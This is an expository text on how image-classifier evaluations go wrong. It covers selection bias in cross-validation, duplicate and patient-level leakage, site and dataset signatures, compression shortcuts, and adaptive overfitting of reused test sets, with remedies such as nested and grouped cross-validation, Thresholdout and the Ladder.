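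Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias with simulated gene data. They generated at least 1,000 data sets of 40 samples, 20 with each label, and gave every sample 6,000 measurements of random noise. For each data set, they tuned a classifier by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validation error, then tested it on 20,000 new samples. Its true error averaged 50%, because the noise carried no information about the labels. The cross-validation error of the chosen settings averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. In more than a fifth of the data sets, the cross-validation error was over 20 points too low.

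Nested cross-validation removes this gain by treating the choice as part of training:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining pictures for every candidate, and pick the best.
3. Train the winner on all the remaining pictures and test it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for the other outer folds and average their scores.

With five outer folds, the best of the 100 guessers would score about 60% on the 160 pictures used to choose it and 50% on the 40 pictures in the outer fold. Only the 50% counts. Stone had already described such a "two-deep" analysis in 1974. The result describes the whole procedure, including the choice, and different outer folds may well pick different winners. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for a different scheme, which corrects the width of the intervals.)

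When Varma and Simon used nested cross-validation on pure noise, the estimated error averaged 54.2%, much closer to the true 50% but slightly too high. They attributed the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a classifier trained on noise has a true error of 50% however many samples it gets. A likelier cause is that leaving out one sample leaves 19 with its label and 20 with the other. The average of the 19 is slightly less precise, so the left-out sample tends to lie a little closer to the average of the wrong group. On data with a real difference between the groups, the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%.

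The gain is smaller for classifiers with few settings. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used a classifier with only two settings on 13 small benchmark data sets. On all 13 sets, choosing the settings once on all the data, before cross-validation, gave a lower error than choosing them afresh within each fold. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and was often as large as the differences between competing classifiers.

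Cawley and Talbot also showed that tuning classifiers by different procedures can create a misleading difference between them. Three classifiers did not differ significantly in error when each was tuned separately on every training set. Many researchers had taken a shortcut, tuning on the first five training sets and using the median settings for all of them. When only one of the three classifiers was tuned this way, its error was significantly lower than that of the other two.

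Nested cross-validation requires much more training than ordinary cross-validation. With 100 candidates and five folds at both levels, developers must train 2,505 classifiers instead of 500. This is manageable for small models but not for large networks, whose developers mostly use one validation set to choose a model and a separate test set for the final measurement. Like nested cross-validation, this keeps the data used for the final measurement out of the choice, as long as the developers don't use the test set until the end.

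### Copies of the same picture

All these methods assume that held-out pictures are new to the classifier. Picture collections from the web often violate this assumption, because the same photograph appears on many pages in different sizes, crops and colours. A random split can then put one version in the training set and another in the test set. This overlap, called leakage, lets a classifier score well on the test set by memorising training pictures, which the split was meant to detect.

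In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for such copies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two widely used collections of very small web photographs with 10 and 100 labels. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures. They trained a network on each collection and used its internal features to find the most similar training picture for every test picture, because a search for identical pixels would have missed most of the copies. A person then looked through the pairs, starting with the closest, until 20 in a row were clearly different. They found duplicates in the training set for 286 test pictures in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100.

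A 110-layer network misclassified none of these duplicates in CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of them in CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of the full test sets. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from the original source and retested six networks. Error rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and only two swapped places on CIFAR-10.

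Part of this rise probably comes from the replacement pictures, which seem to have been harder than the average test picture. The 110-layer network made 51 more mistakes on the new CIFAR-10 test set, although at most 325 pictures had changed. That means it got about 16% of the new pictures wrong, three times its usual rate. Deleting the 286 duplicates instead of replacing them would have raised its error from 5.3% to about 5.4%. For CIFAR-100, where duplicates were more common, deleting them would have raised it from 26.1% to about 28.3%.

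If a share d of the test pictures are copies and the classifier's error on new pictures is e, the copies can lower the measured error by at most d · e. Copies making up 10% of the test set therefore matter little for a classifier that is 99% accurate on new pictures. This may partly explain why *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which describes a large network trained on 300 million pictures, reports that removing near-duplicates from its test sets barely changed the results. The copies may also have had little effect because they were in a collection used for earlier, general training, not in the final training set with the labels of the test.

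Video produces many more near-copies, because at 25 frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical. If developers assign 80% of the frames to training at random, a test frame has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. Developers can avoid this by putting each recording entirely in either the training or the test set. Beery and colleagues split their wildlife photographs into even and odd days, which similarly kept nearly all pictures of one passing animal on the same side.

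### Slices of the same patient

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head is a three-dimensional picture, but many classifiers process it as a stack of flat slices. If developers shuffle 5,000 slices from 100 patients, 50 from each, and hold out 1,000, each patient will have about 40 slices in training and 10 in the test set. The chance that a given test slice comes from a patient with no slices in training is less than one in 10³⁴. Even with only three slices per patient, about 96% of test slices would have at least one other slice from the same patient in training.

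Slices of one patient's head resemble each other much more than they resemble slices of other heads, and they share a diagnosis. A network can therefore recognise the patient and repeat the label from training without having learned anything about the disease. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, the held-out data are no longer independent of the model.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured the effect by training three networks on the same scans with both kinds of split. Their figures for accuracy on single slices were as follows:

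| Scans | Split by patient | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, 200 people | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's disease, 34 people | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's disease, 200 people | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Random labels, 200 people | 49–53% | 94–96% |

The bottom row is the clearest evidence. The researchers labelled each person "patient" or "healthy" at random, so the networks could learn only to recognise individuals, yet they still scored about 95% when the split was by slice. The result for Parkinson's disease is nearly as bad. The networks were guessing, but a reader who saw only the split by slice would conclude that they could diagnose the disease almost perfectly.

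Reducing the Alzheimer's data from 200 people to 34 lowered the accuracy under the split by patient but not under the split by slice. A smaller group makes the disease harder to learn, but a network can still recognise people whose slices appear in both the training and test sets. Leakage is therefore most misleading in small studies, which have the most reason to use cross-validation. However, the networks fitted their training scans far better than the scans of new people, and Yagis and colleagues accept that better training might have narrowed the gap.

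They also list nine published studies that clearly made this kind of mistake, with reported accuracies from 90% to 99.9%. One reported 96% on the same collection of Alzheimer's scans, using a similar network. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart scans, notes that papers with randomly chosen test images usually report more than 95% accuracy, while papers that separate the patients report 60 to 90%. These papers also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than Yagis and colleagues' experiment.

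The problem was still common in 2026. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, examined a popular public collection of 7,200 brain scans with and without tumours. Its curator had released a new version in February 2026 and said he had removed the duplicates and the overlap between training and test pictures. The researchers searched again for copies, including mirrored and rotated ones, and found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test pictures (79%) had a copy in the training set. They also traced 917 test pictures to an older collection that recorded the patients' identities, and all but two of these shared a patient with the training set. Only 87 test pictures had neither a copy in the training set nor a known patient in common with it.

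Duong and colleagues had at first kept only duplicate scans together when dividing the data into folds. When they also kept each patient's scans in the same fold, accuracy fell by a further 3 to 8 points. They had set out to test the claim, made in several papers, that adding a simulated quantum circuit improves a network. The circuit didn't improve it, and leakage had a larger effect than the differences debated in such papers.

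### Processing the pictures before the split

Information can also leak when developers process the data before splitting it. If they subtract the average brightness of the whole collection from every picture, the test pictures affect the training pictures, though the effect is negligible with thousands of pictures.

Choosing features before cross-validation is much more dangerous. With 6,000 measurements of pure noise, about 300 will differ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. If researchers keep those 300 and then cross-validate, they have already used the held-out samples to select measurements that separate those samples correctly. Varma and Simon cite earlier work in which this produced error estimates close to zero on data with no real difference between the groups.

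In image research, a common form of the mistake is to make altered copies of the pictures before splitting the data, which puts rotated or brightened copies of training pictures in the test set. The remedy is to split the original pictures first, then use only the training part for every later step that learns from the data, including choosing features.

### Splits by patient, place or date

Developers can prevent most leakage by shuffling groups instead of pictures. Grouped cross-validation puts every picture from one patient, recording or hospital in the same fold. In the leave-one-site-out version, each hospital or camera location in turn is the whole test set. Developers can also split by date, training on older pictures and testing on newer ones. Stone mentions an early example from criminology, in which the two samples could be several years apart.

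The formula for the fall in accuracy, (q − q′) · (a − b), also applies here. Grouping makes it possible for a cue's link to the label to differ between training and test pictures, but only if the link differs between the groups. Each kind of split therefore exposes some cues and leaves others hidden:

| Kept together in one fold | Cues it can expose | Cues that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | Details of a single picture without copies | The patient's identity, and everything below |
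| All pictures of a patient | The patient's individual anatomy | A hospital's scanner or marker |
| All pictures from a period | Lighting or equipment of that period | A marker in use throughout |
| All pictures from a site | The background, scanner or marker of that site | A habit shared by every site |

Suppose ten hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays. In five of them 80% of the patients are ill, and in the other five 20% are. A classifier that recognises each hospital's marker and always gives the more common diagnosis there is right 80% of the time, whether the developers split the data by picture or by patient. If they hold out a whole hospital instead, the classifier has not seen its marker before, and its accuracy drops to 50% if it guesses at random.

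A classifier that falls back on the more common diagnosis in its training data does even worse. Leaving out a hospital where most patients are ill means the training data contain more healthy patients than ill ones, so the classifier answers "healthy" and is right only 20% of the time. A careless grouped split can thus make a classifier look worse than it is, so developers should try to give every fold a similar mix of labels.

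Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*. They studied The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of microscope slides of tumours from many hospitals. Hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently, and a network trained to identify the hospital from the slide had an average AUC between 0.96 and 1.00, depending on the type of cancer. Standardising the colours reduced the AUC only modestly, to no less than 0.85.

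The researchers then trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of the tumours and patients, such as mutations, survival and ancestry. They compared ordinary three-fold cross-validation with what they call preserved-site cross-validation, which puts all slides from one hospital in the same fold. They assigned hospitals to folds using quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to make the share of patients with the characteristic being predicted as equal as possible across the folds. The folds were perfectly balanced for 32 of the 58 characteristics and badly unbalanced for seven.

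The AUC fell by 0.069 on average when all of a hospital's images stayed in the same fold. The networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 characteristics that they could predict under ordinary cross-validation. For breast cancer, the AUC for the patient's ancestry dropped from 0.798 to 0.507. Hospitals serve different populations, so a network that recognises a hospital's staining can predict ancestry without using the tumour. Predictions of characteristics that pathologists can see under the microscope, such as tumour grade, mostly remained accurate. The networks had therefore probably been using the hospitals' staining and scanning habits to predict many of the other characteristics.

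A fall in the score does not always prove this. Some of the mutations were rare, so their scores varied a lot by chance. Howard and colleagues also note that their folds can hide a real biological link if it occurs at only one hospital.

Splitting by group also leaves fewer independent test cases than pictures. If a classifier is 70% accurate on 1,000 independent slices, the margin of error is 2.8 points. If the slices come from 20 patients and the classifier gets each patient's slices all right or all wrong, the margin is 20 points. The wider margin is the correct one for those slices, and splitting them at random does not change the number of patients.

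In some collections no grouping works. In the tank story, holding out either of the two days would leave only one label to train on, though developers who tried it would at least notice the problem. The brain-tumour collection has a similar fault. According to its curator, all the scans without a tumour come from one older collection and the scans with a tumour come from others. Any difference between these sources is therefore correlated with the diagnosis in every fold, even when all of a patient's scans are in the same fold.

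A cue can also be common to all sites. Yagis and colleagues mention rulers and pen marks in medical pictures as possible examples. If doctors at every clinic lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, the ruler predicts the diagnosis in each clinic's pictures, and leaving out one clinic at a time will not reveal that a classifier relies on it. Howard and colleagues recommend testing on slides from outside The Cancer Genome Atlas because a whole collection can also have a recognisable signature.

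## Collections with a recognisable signature, from 2008

Photographs, like the slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, carry traces of how people made and stored them. The lighting, the photographer's habits and the software that resized the file all leave marks, many of them invisible. Random splits do not reveal these traces, but since 2008 researchers have exposed them with tasks that a classifier should fail, such as identifying a person from a patch of empty wall.

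### Patches of background

Shamir (2008), in *Evaluation of Face Datasets*, cut a small rectangle showing no face or hair from every picture in several well-known face collections. He trained a classifier to name the person from the rectangle alone. The classifier represented each rectangle as 2,633 numbers for its texture, edges and brightness, and compared it with the training rectangles. Shamir trained on 80% of each person's pictures, tested on the rest, and averaged the results of 50 random splits.

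| Collection | People | Accuracy from the patch | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale B | 10 | 99% | 10% |
| Essex | 100 | 97% | 1% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 94% | 10% |
| ORL | 40 | 79% | 2.5% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 73% | 4.5% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 58% | 2.6% |
| Color FERET | 994 | 13.5% | 0.1% |

The ORL and Essex results have an ordinary explanation, since most of the ORL patches include a little clothing and the makers of the Essex collection deliberately gave each person a different background. But the JAFFE patches look blank, and the Yale B pictures show the same objects behind everyone. Shamir blamed artefacts of how the pictures were taken and suggested photographing each person on several days. If all of one person's pictures come from a single sitting, slight differences in light or focus identify the sitting and therefore the person, much as the bubbles identified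 Dietterich's insects.

Shamir also proposed a correction for face-recognition scores. Let C be a program's accuracy on the faces, B the accuracy from background alone, and N the number of people. The corrected accuracy is

P = C − (B − 1/N)

With the patch score for Yale B, the formula would give even a perfect program only 1 − (0.99 − 0.10) = 0.11. This is too harsh, because the formula gives no credit for recognising a face if the background would also have identified the person, and a program may well recognise faces in such pictures. The patch test shows that a high score on Yale B is poor evidence of face recognition, but it can't measure how much of the score came from the faces.

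Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, extended the test to nine collections of objects and scenes, using patches of 20 by 20 pixels. Accuracy was 7.6% on PASCAL, a set of varied photographs from the web, where chance was 5.3%. It was 70.6% on COIL-100, a set of pictures of a hundred household objects against black, where chance was 1%. However, the patches came from the centre of the picture, so they usually showed part of the object. An object's colour is legitimate evidence of its label, especially in COIL-100, where each label stands for one particular object in 72 views.

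The clearest result came from NEC Animals, a collection with a standard background. The classifier chose the correct label from 60 options 33.7% of the time, against 1.7% by chance, using only a patch from the bottom right corner that contained no part of the animal.

Model and Shamir also checked the centre patches by training the classifier to tell patches of cars from patches of animals in one collection, then testing it on patches from another. Accuracy was 63 to 73% within each of four collections but 48 to 52% between them, which is no better than guessing, so what the classifier learned in one collection did not carry over to another. COIL-100 was not among the four, so its high score may still have come largely from the objects.

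Neural networks can use the same traces. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, describe a 2021 study in which a network identified the person in Yale Faces B from a 20-by-20-pixel corner patch 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% by chance. On Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, its accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

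Many pictures have no empty background to cut out. For these, Erukude and colleagues suggest training and testing the network again on filtered copies of the whole pictures. One of their filters is a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail. They expect filtering to lower accuracy if the network uses the visible content, but not if it uses traces of the imaging process. Accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on Imagenette, a set of varied photographs, stayed at 100% on COIL-20, and rose from 70% to 80% on Yale Faces. This is thin evidence, because Yale Faces has only 165 pictures, about 25 of them for testing, so the rise amounts to two or three pictures. Erukude and colleagues also warn that a collection can pass their test and still be biased.

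### Naming the collection

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a simple linear classifier to name which of 12 popular collections a picture came from, using 1,000 training pictures from each. It was right on 39% of new pictures, against 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training pictures. The makers of most of these collections had wanted to sample the visual world in all its variety, and if they had succeeded, their samples would have been indistinguishable.

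Some of the differences were deliberate, since one collection favoured city streets and another single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the pictures of five collections. The classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The most recognisable cars from Caltech-101 were shown from the side, those from ImageNet were racing cars, and those from PASCAL were shown at unusual angles.

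A signature that every picture in a collection shares does no harm within that collection, because it carries no information about which pictures contain a car. It becomes a shortcut when developers pool collections with different mixes of labels, as in the brain-tumour collection whose tumour-free scans all came from one source. It also matters when a classifier trained to recognise cars in one collection has to find them in another.

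### Testing on another collection

Torralba and Efros measured this second effect by training classifiers to find pictures of cars in each of six collections and testing every classifier on all six. They scored the results by average precision, which grades a ranking, as the AUC does. The classifier gives each test picture a score, and the tester sorts the pictures from the highest score to the lowest. At each rank k where a car appears, the tester works out what share of the top k pictures contain cars. In its simplest form, average precision is the mean of these shares:

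AP = (1/P) · Σ (cars among the top k pictures) / k

P is the number of pictures with cars, and the sum runs over the ranks at which they appear. If there are three such pictures, at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3, or 0.87. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of test pictures that have cars. That share was 50 in 1,050, so guessing would score about 0.05, or 5 on a scale of 100.

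| Training collection | Average precision at home | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

Average precision fell by about half when classifiers were tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on. Caltech-101 and MSRC, which were much easier than the rest, had the largest drops, but the average still fell from 38.7 to 22.6 among the other four collections.

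PASCAL, with a loss of only 7%, is a weak exception. For pictures of people, classifiers trained on PASCAL and ImageNet even scored higher on the other collections, averaging 27.1 and 33.9 against 20.7 on their own, but this was because some of those collections were easy. On SUN09, LabelMe and each other's collection, they averaged only 12.2 and 10.6. The ImageNet car classifier is a more convincing exception, since it scored 36.0 on PASCAL, slightly more than the classifier trained on PASCAL itself.

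Torralba and Efros list four likely causes of the losses:

- Selection bias comes from where the makers look for pictures. A keyword search returns only certain kinds.
- Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as putting the object in the centre. When Torralba and Efros searched the web for mugs, almost all of them had the handle on the right.
- Label bias arises when people use words differently, so that one labeller's "grass" is another's "lawn".
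- Negative-set bias comes from the pictures without the object, which determine what the classifier learns to tell cars from.

"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011) tested whether each collection's negative examples, those that are not cars, were too narrow. It kept the test cars from a detector's own collection but drew the negative test examples from all six collections. Average precision fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for the SUN09 car detector, and by less for the LabelMe and PASCAL detectors. The ImageNet detector, which had trained on more varied negatives, did not get worse.

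Negative pictures can also weaken a shortcut. Nearly every photograph of a boat shows water, so a classifier can find boats by finding water. But if the collection also includes many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats, a classifier that relies on water makes mistakes even on a random split.

A classifier that does worse on another collection has not necessarily used a shortcut. Torralba and Efros point out that no reasonable algorithm trained only on racing cars seen from behind will recognise a family car from the side. The drop does show that training pictures are less useful for other collections. They estimated that one LabelMe picture of a car was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL picture for training a PASCAL car detector. A developer with 1,250 PASCAL pictures would have needed about 50,000 from LabelMe for a modest improvement.

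These experiments used hand-designed descriptions of pictures, such as counts of edges in different directions. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) repeated them with features from a neural network, which are the numbers computed in its later layers. The network features made collections easier to tell apart. Whether they helped a classifier work on other collections depended on the object. A car classifier trained on ETH80, a collection of toys, reached an average precision of 90.9 on real cars from another collection, MSRCORID, compared with about 25 for the older features. A cow classifier trained on ETH80 scored 90.1 on ETH80 itself and 5.3 on MSRCORID.

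Negative pictures again accounted for much of the loss. A cow classifier trained on MSRCORID scored 97.7 on that collection but averaged 21.3 on three others. When Tommasi and colleagues tested it on cows from those three collections and negative pictures from MSRCORID, the average rose to 57.3.

### Web-scale collections

Later collections are far larger, and their makers select less by hand. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming experiment with three of them: YFCC (100 million pictures from the photo site Flickr), CC (12 million from the wider web) and DataComp (a billion). They trained a modern network on a million pictures from each. It correctly identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.

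People found the task much harder. Twenty researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Those with experience in computer vision did no better than the others.

As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise the training images when there were few enough of them, but it classified only about 33% of new images correctly, as expected by chance when the samples do not differ systematically.

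Liu and He also tested whether the network relied on technical traces such as compression. They retrained it after altering the training and test pictures in the same way. Accuracy was still 80.2% after strong changes of colour, 75.1% with heavy noise, and 68.4% when the pictures were reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network was using more than technical traces. In support, they found that the features it learned by telling collections apart were of some use for recognising objects. A simple classifier built on these features identified ImageNet's 1,000 categories with up to 34.8% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for features from a network with random weights.

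### Traces of resizing

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, were suspicious of Liu and He's finding that a network with only 7,000 weights had reached 72.4% on the same task. That is far above the human average, although such a small network can hardly understand pictures better than people do. Saleknia and Sabokrou noticed that the three collections differ in the original size of their pictures. Networks usually require a fixed size, here 224 by 224 pixels, so developers enlarge small pictures and shrink large ones. Enlarging a picture blurs its fine detail, while shrinking packs the detail more tightly, so the original size leaves a trace after resizing.

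Three networks trained to name the collection an image came from reached accuracies of 84 to 87%. They were then shown artificial textures with no recognisable content. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 made at 640 by 640, a size common in CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. Original size alone could therefore push the networks' answers towards one collection.

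In another experiment they reduced every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, which partly covers the earlier traces. Accuracy fell to between 68 and 72%. They also shrank each picture to 224 by 224, enlarged it again, and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences scored 88 to 89%, higher than networks trained on the pictures themselves.

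The experiments show that resizing traces matter, but they don't completely isolate their effect. Reducing a picture to 112 pixels also removes real detail, and the difference pictures still contain the outlines of objects. Liu and He still scored 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels, a reduction that should destroy most fine traces of earlier resizing, so some of the remaining signal was probably content or layout.

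To measure the differences in content, Saleknia and Sabokrou avoided training on collection names altogether:

1. They computed features for every picture with DINOv2, a network that its makers had trained without labels to give similar descriptions to differently cropped and coloured versions of one picture.
2. They condensed each description to 20 numbers.
3. They had a standard algorithm sort the pictures into three groups by similarity.
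4. They matched the groups to the three collections in whichever way gave the most correct answers.

The match was correct for 47.0% of the pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou call this near chance and conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content. In a check, the same procedure recovered the ten categories of CIFAR-10 with 81.8% accuracy, so it can find groups that differ clearly in content.

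"Near chance" understates a score almost 14 points above the 33.3% expected by chance. The correctly grouped pictures also had clear themes, with people and interiors from CC, products and logos from DataComp, and outdoor scenes from YFCC. The method can find only differences that DINOv2's features represent, and only if they are among the main ways the pictures vary. If two collections both contained equal numbers of cars and animals, but one had only racing cars, the algorithm would probably separate cars from animals and miss the difference between the collections.

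Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that the result depends on the pretrained features. They tried a second network, which gave 47.3%, and larger versions of DINOv2, which gave about 46%. But a linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features, with the collection names as labels, reached 66.9%, so the features held more information about the source than was apparent from the grouping. Some of that information was technical, since a similar classifier could tell DataComp pictures from artificially sharpened copies of themselves 76.6% of the time, against 50% by chance. It is therefore uncertain how much content contributed to the 84.7%.

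### Compression settings tied to labels

In August 2026, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues showed in *Invisible Shortcuts* that technical traces can become shortcuts in ordinary object recognition as well as in the artificial task of naming a collection. They worked with JPEG, the usual format for photographs, which saves space by discarding detail. One setting controls how much detail to discard, and another controls whether to store colour more coarsely than brightness.

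Stojnić and colleagues chose 22 combinations of these settings and assigned one at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They then recompressed all the training pictures. With probability p, a picture received its category's combination, and otherwise one of the 22 at random. Compression therefore agreed with the category in a share

q = p + (1 − p)/22

of the pictures. This is about 5% at p = 0, 52% at p = 0.5, and 100% at p = 1. About 45 categories share each combination, so compression alone could not identify a category. It could still settle the choice between two similar breeds of dog.

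They trained a separate network for each of several values of p and measured its accuracy on two kinds of test picture: those recompressed by the same rule as the training pictures, and the untouched originals. As p increased, accuracy rose on the recompressed pictures and fell on the originals. The loss was negligible when the link was weak and grew as the link strengthened. Testing on a random held-out part of the recompressed collection would have shown only the rise.

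The researchers also measured this reliance directly. They classified each test picture by finding the most similar training pictures. They did this twice, once with the test picture's compression applied to training pictures of the correct category and once with it applied to those of all the other categories. A network whose features did not depend on compression would score the same both times. The gap between the two scores grew with p. Networks trained with the JPEG link also picked up more traces of resizing and of the camera's make, although neither had been part of the experiment.

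Weaker links of this kind exist without any intervention. In a large web collection, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. The effect on ordinary ImageNet training was small: the gap between the two compression conditions was 2.7 percentage points. Adding random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey during training reduced the gap to 1.4 points, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point.

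### Detectors of AI-generated pictures

Sensitivity to fine traces can help a program detect AI-generated pictures, because the program has to find small differences between their pixels and those of photographs. Stojnić and colleagues tried their networks on this task without training the networks themselves any further. The one trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% across 19 sets of generated pictures, where guessing gives 50%, and those trained with a strong JPEG link did noticeably better.

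A detector can also learn how the makers of its training collection saved the files. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues documented this in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) for GenImage, a large collection for training such detectors. Its real photographs were JPEG files of many sizes, while its generated pictures were in a format that discards no detail and came in a few fixed sizes. Detectors trained on the collection learned to use these differences. This would raise their scores on a random split, but they could then mistake a generated picture saved as a JPEG for a photograph. When the researchers removed the differences in compression and size from the training data, two detectors improved by more than 11 percentage points on pictures from generators they had not trained on.

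## Whether reused test sets wear out, from 2015

A test set can become misleading through repeated use, even when nothing is wrong with its pictures. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on CIFAR-10. They all used the same 10,000 test pictures, and each involved many unreported evaluations. Published scores influence what the next team tries, so later classifiers are not independent of the test set. Their scores can therefore rise in ways that don't carry over to new pictures, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. Theorists showed in 2015 that it could quickly make a test set unreliable, but when other researchers gathered new test pictures a few years later, they found very little of it.

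### Fixed and adaptive choice

For a classifier chosen before the test, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the test error r on n pictures differs from the population error R by more than ε:

P( |r − R| > ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

If a team fixes k classifiers in advance, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to an acceptable failure chance d and solving for ε gives

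ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

ε grows slowly with the number of classifiers tested, k, because k appears only inside a logarithm. ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers use as a test set, has 50,000 pictures. With that many pictures and d = 0.05, ε is 1.0 percentage point for 1,000 classifiers and 1.3 percentage points for a million.

The argument breaks down if the team looks at the first score before designing the second classifier. A test on n pictures has n + 1 possible scores, and each might lead the team to a different next step. As Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, point out, up to (n + 1)^(k − 1) different classifiers could therefore come up in k rounds. The bound has to cover all of them, including those the team never built, because it would have built them if the test pictures had been slightly different. With this number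 in place of k, the logarithm grows in proportion to k, and apart from a slowly growing factor the bound becomes

√( k/n )

For 1,000 classifiers and 50,000 pictures, that is about 14 percentage points, up to constants.

A simple strategy can inflate scores on a reused test set in this way. Suppose a contestant faces 50,000 pictures with two equally common labels and submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. About half of them score slightly above 50% by luck, and the contestant reverses the answers of the rest. Each classifier now beats chance by only about 0.18 points on average, but a majority vote of all 1,000 scores about 54.5%. The vote scores only 50% on new pictures. Keeping the best single guesser would have gained only 0.7 points. The gain from voting is about a third of the 14 points given by √(k/n), where k is the number of classifiers and n the number of pictures, but it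 grows at the same rate. Mania and colleagues note that the strategy resembles the ordinary practice of combining selected models.

In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated a more natural version of the mistake in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. An analyst had 20,000 cases with 10,000 measurements each, all random noise, and used half of the cases for training and half as a held-out set. She picked the 500 measurements most strongly correlated with the label in training, kept only those whose correlation had the same sign and was large enough in both halves, and let them vote on the label. The classifier scored over 63% on both halves, although no classifier could have beaten chance on new data. The held-out score was too high because she had used the held-out set to choose the measurements.

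### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed to protect the held-out set by limiting how much an analyst can learn about it. They borrowed the idea from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. A procedure M is differentially private if replacing a single item in the data, which turns data set S into S′, barely changes the probability of any set of results O:

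P( M(S) in O ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(S′) in O ) + δ

Here ε and δ are small numbers. Adapting to particular test pictures means depending on them, so a procedure that depends very little on any one picture cannot adapt far. For δ = 0, Dwork and colleagues proved that if an analyst chooses a classifier using only the results of such a procedure, the chance that its score on the n held-out items is off by more than ε is at most 6 · exp(−ε²n). This guarantee is almost as good as the one for a classifier fixed in advance.

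Their practical method, Thresholdout, lets the analyst do anything with the training set but stands between her and the held-out set:

1. The analyst submits a classifier, and Thresholdout computes its accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, to which Thresholdout adds a little random noise, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the held-out set roughly agrees.
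3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that its budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. The budget limits how often the training score may be badly wrong. In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout kept the analyst from fitting the held-out set. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 measurements carried a weak signal, enough for an accuracy of about 61% at best, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

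These experiments used a different kind of noise and looser settings than the proof requires, so the theorem does not cover them. Thresholdout is also poorly suited to large neural networks. They often classify nearly every training picture correctly, so their training accuracy is far above their held-out accuracy, and almost every query would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues also cite a result that limits all such methods. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can correctly answer many more than n² arbitrary adaptive queries.

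### The Ladder

Avrim Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method in 2015 for public competitions, where contestants mainly need to know who is ahead. Their algorithm, the Ladder, reports only clear improvements on the best result so far:

1. The organisers choose a step size η, such as one percentage point.
2. The Ladder computes the error of each new submission on the held-out set.
3. If this error is lower than the best published error by more than η, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
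4. Otherwise it publishes the old best again.

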